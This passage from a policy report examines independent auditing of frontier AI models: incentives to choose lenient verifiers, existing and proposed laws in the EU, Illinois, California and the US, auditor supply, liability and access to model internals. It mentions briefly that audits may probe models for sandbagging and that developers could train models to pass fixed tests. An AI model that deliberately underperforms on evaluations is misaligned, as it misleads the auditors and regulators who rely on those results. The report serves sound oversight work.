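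A certified developer would gain a mark that customers recognise, and might also be able to buy insurance. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), insurers find it hard to cover catastrophic AI risks because they have no trusted outside assessment to rely on. Legislators could also let a developer use its certificate as a defence in court.

That last reward could backfire if developers choose their own verifiers. In the earlier example, 10% of models have a serious defect, a missed defect costs customers $20 million, and investigating and repairing a flagged model costs $2 million. Suppose two licensed verifiers each raise false alarms on 5% of sound models, but one catches more defects and charges more.

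| | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Share of defects caught | 80% | 50% |
| Fee | $1,000,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected cost of investigation and repair | $250,000 | $190,000 |
| Expected customer losses from missed defects | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Developer's cost if customers bear those losses | $1,250,000 | $790,000 |
| Developer's cost if it bears them itself | $1,650,000 | $1,790,000 |

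The strict verifier is better for everyone overall, but the developer prefers the lenient one unless the developer bears more than about 77% of the losses. If the reward for certification is protection from lawsuits, the developer bears a smaller share, which makes the lenient verifier more attractive. Competition between verifiers would then lower standards even if every verifier were honest.

Competition could also raise standards. If hospitals or insurers knew which verifier was strict, they could insist on its certificate. The state could help by testing verifiers on models with planted faults, publishing the scores and refusing a licence to any that catch too few. Verifiers above that minimum could still compete on price, speed and how few false alarms they raise, which developers care about. Taking the choice of verifier away from the developer, as the Gujarat researchers did with pollution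 auditors, would remove the incentive to shop around.

### What the laws require

In the table, a dash stands for an unconfirmed entry.

| Rule | Who must be audited | By whom | With what access | Who gets the report | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act makes developers of the riskiest general-purpose models evaluate them; outside evaluation comes in through the voluntary Code | Outside evaluators, for developers that sign the Code | "Appropriate" access; 20 business days for most evaluations | – | The Act's duties on these models began in August 2025 |
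| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year | A third party that the developer retains | – | – | – |
| California SB 813 | Nobody yet | Verification organisations that the state recognises | – | – | Criteria for applicants due by 1 May 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody yet; it sets standards for auditors who check compliance with state law | Auditors on a state register | – | – | Key work on the register due by 1 December 2027 |
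| FRONTIER Act | AI developers, if Congress passes it | Independent verifiers | – | – | Still a bill |
| White House Accord | Six companies that pledged it voluntarily | "An independent external auditor or evaluator" | – | – | Signed 29 September 2026 |

Illinois has the clearest audit requirement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes the section of SB 315 that requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The same section requires them to hire a third party every year to audit "compliance with the requirements of this Section".

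A compliance audit is narrower than a model evaluation. Suppose a developer's framework promises an outside biology test before each major release and doesn't mention deception. The auditor can check that the biology test took place and report full compliance, although no outsider has ever tested the model for deception. This difference helps explain how NPR could report that no law yet requires outside evaluations, even though Illinois requires an outside audit.

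The EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate their riskiest models, but the commitments on outside evaluators are in the Code of Practice, which a developer may decline to sign. These rules are also easy to misread. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists the Code among regulatory requirements for third-party evaluation, whereas NPR says the EU only recommends such evaluation.

The FRONTIER Act would write testing requirements into US federal law. Jefferson Public Radio reports that California Republican Jay Obernolte supports it and that Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote in September. The White House Accord, by contrast, signalled that the government would not regulate for now. It is a voluntary pledge that leaves each company to decide who is independent enough.

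### What California's experts advised

On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on both California laws, and he convened four experts to recommend further changes. The deadlines in the table come from Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

Two of the proposals he sent the experts concerned auditors, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. One would make frontier companies embed a designated verification organisation in their labs. The other would have outsiders verify the safety documents that companies already file, under standards "deemed adequate by an independent verification organization", so a private body would decide what was adequate.

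The recommendations, published on 18 November, give that decision to the state. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they call for the state to set baseline standards and for companies to be required to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Neither this account nor CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists a duty to embed assessors on site. An assessor inside the company could more easily verify a model during training, but one could also do so through regular visits or remote access. California therefore appears to have put off Newsom's question about embedding assessors, at least in what it has announced.

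The experts also want the state to license verification organisations and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. They suggest considering whether officials, rather than the companies, should assign auditors. At a state Senate hearing in October, METR's Rif Saurous had said that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. State assignment would relieve some of that pressure.

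Another recommendation is to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which could help some embedded assessors. Faculty's staff at Anthropic might well count as contractors because Anthropic pays for their work, but METR's unpaid assessors might not unless a new law named them.

The experts' idea for funding CalCompute, a planned public computing service, is to add a surcharge to the fees that AI companies pay auditors. This looks less well suited to auditing, because it would raise nothing from an assessment METR does for free and would make audits more expensive wherever they remained voluntary. Legislators can start turning the recommendations into bills on 7 December.

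### Would compulsory audits do only the minimum?

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. Assessors may then find it harder to persuade a company to make deeper changes.

Gujarat's compulsory pollution audits partly support his view, but they worked much better once researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind the California bills, thinks strong legal requirements can prevent audits done for show. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work.

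The objection also assumes that voluntary audits do more than a legal minimum would require, and some don't. SecureBio had four business days with Astra. A legal minimum of 20 business days would have given it five times as long, even if OpenAI had allowed no more than that.

O'Shaughnessy's point about persuasion is harder to answer. An engineer may be less frank with a consultant who could cause the company to lose its certificate than with one who has come to help. A developer could hire one provider to look for faults privately and have another conduct the compulsory audit.

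### Would a fixed standard freeze bad methods?

In Fathom's article, Brown says there are no firm standards yet for what counts as sufficient testing. If a law named today's best test, developers might still be running it years after a better one appeared, and they would have a strong incentive to train their models to pass it.

Keeping test questions secret helps. SecureBio regularly compares models' scores on its private questions with their scores on the rest. But secrecy may not be enough. Dave and colleagues simulated a market of six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, investors and 51 groups of customers. When the evaluator kept part of its tests private, scores moved closer to customers' satisfaction on most tests but further from it on a few. A simulation can't show that real companies would behave this way, and they offer theirs only as a source of hypotheses. But it suggests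 that a regulator should keep checking whether a test still measures what people care about.

Fathom replies that standards should be "floors, not ceilings". Rumman Chowdhury, whose company Humane Intelligence builds tools for evaluators, wants standards to specify what an evaluation must accomplish but not which test to use. A law written this way could require a verifier to report its error rates, what access it had and the exact model it tested, but let it choose its method.

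That flexibility also makes it easier for a verifier to be lenient. Chowdhury says she currently works with every client to define what "good" means for its system. This makes sense when a carmaker wants to know whether an AI assistant distracts drivers, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release, because the developer would be helping to set the standard it has to meet. A regulator could set the acceptable level of risk and let verifiers choose how to measure the risk.

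### Are there enough auditors?

Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Suppose California required an assessment the size of Apollo Research's, about two person-years of work, at each of the three stages its experts named. For ten developers that comes to

$$10 \times 3 \times 2 = 60$$

person-years annually, which is more than METR's entire full-time staff could supply. If two separate teams checked each developer, as the researchers' letter suggests, the total would be 120.

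Strict independence rules would further reduce the supply of qualified auditors. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably had some contact with the companies during their careers. A regulator that disqualified all of them might have to license people who know accounting but very little about language models.

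Legislators could first require audits only for the few largest developers and the most serious risks, then extend the requirement as providers train more people. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 only for the most advanced companies. Waiting until there are enough auditors might not work, because few people will train as auditors if nobody is required to pay for audits. But if a law takes effect too early, developers will compete for the few licensed auditors, and the state will be reluctant to revoke a licence.

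### Who pays for a wrong clean report?

If a verifier passes a model that later harms a hospital's patients, the patients might sue the hospital, the developer or the verifier. Fathom says it is almost entirely unresolved who would be liable. Until courts or legislators settle this, verifiers can't easily buy suitable insurance and insurers can't easily price it.

The amounts could be large compared with the fees. In the earlier example, an auditor who catches 80% of defects passes a defective model in 2% of her audits. If she had to cover the customers' full $20 million loss each time, her expected liability would be

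$$0.02 \times \$20\ \text{million} = \$400{,}000$$

for every audit. At AuditBench's best catch rate of 58%, it would be $840,000, more than Brundage and colleagues' highest estimate for the whole cost of an AAL-1 audit. Four such claims would exceed METR's $71 million in commitments. Full liability would make auditors careful, but it could also drive out nonprofits and leave the work to firms with large reserves.

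Total immunity would be worse, because a verifier that hardly tested anything would risk only its reputation. A compromise is to hold verifiers liable only for careless work. A court would then have to decide whether the verifier had done what a competent auditor does, which is difficult while the profession has no agreed standard. AEF-1 or the assurance levels could help, since a verifier that claimed AAL-2 but never repeated any of the company's tests would not have done the work it claimed to do.

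Chowdhury wants legal protection for independent evaluators. Brundage and colleagues would grant safe harbours, which protect auditors from legal action if they act in good faith and follow established best practice, but add that this mustn't leave a liability gap. One could easily open if a certificate protected the developer and a safe harbour protected the verifier. Patients harmed by a defect that a careful verifier missed would then have nobody to claim from. Keeping the developer liable even when it has a certificate would avoid this and give the developer a reason to prefer a strict verifier.

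### Does any rule require looking inside the model?

None of the provisions described above requires interpretability work or white-box access. The EU Code comes closest, because "appropriate" access could include a model's activations, but on the reading set out earlier, a developer can often satisfy it with questions, answers and background information. The Illinois auditor can check compliance from documents. AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it, mainly covers which versions of a model an evaluator can test and with which safeguards.

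The assurance levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues go furthest in calling for access to model internals. At AAL-2, they expect auditors to use some of this access when investigating sandbagging. Only AAL-3 includes white-box access to every model and comprehensive interpretability research. No law refers to these levels, and AAL-3 may not be feasible yet.

A legal duty to use interpretability would be premature. In AuditBench, white-box tools sometimes made the auditing agent perform worse, and a developer could meet such a duty by paying for a probe that nobody had checked. A right of access for verifiers would be more useful. If a verifier could explain why it needed activations or fine-tuning to answer its question, the developer would have to provide secure access or accept a report that listed the question as unresolved. California could include this right in the criteria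 for verification organisations that it must publish by 1 May 2027.
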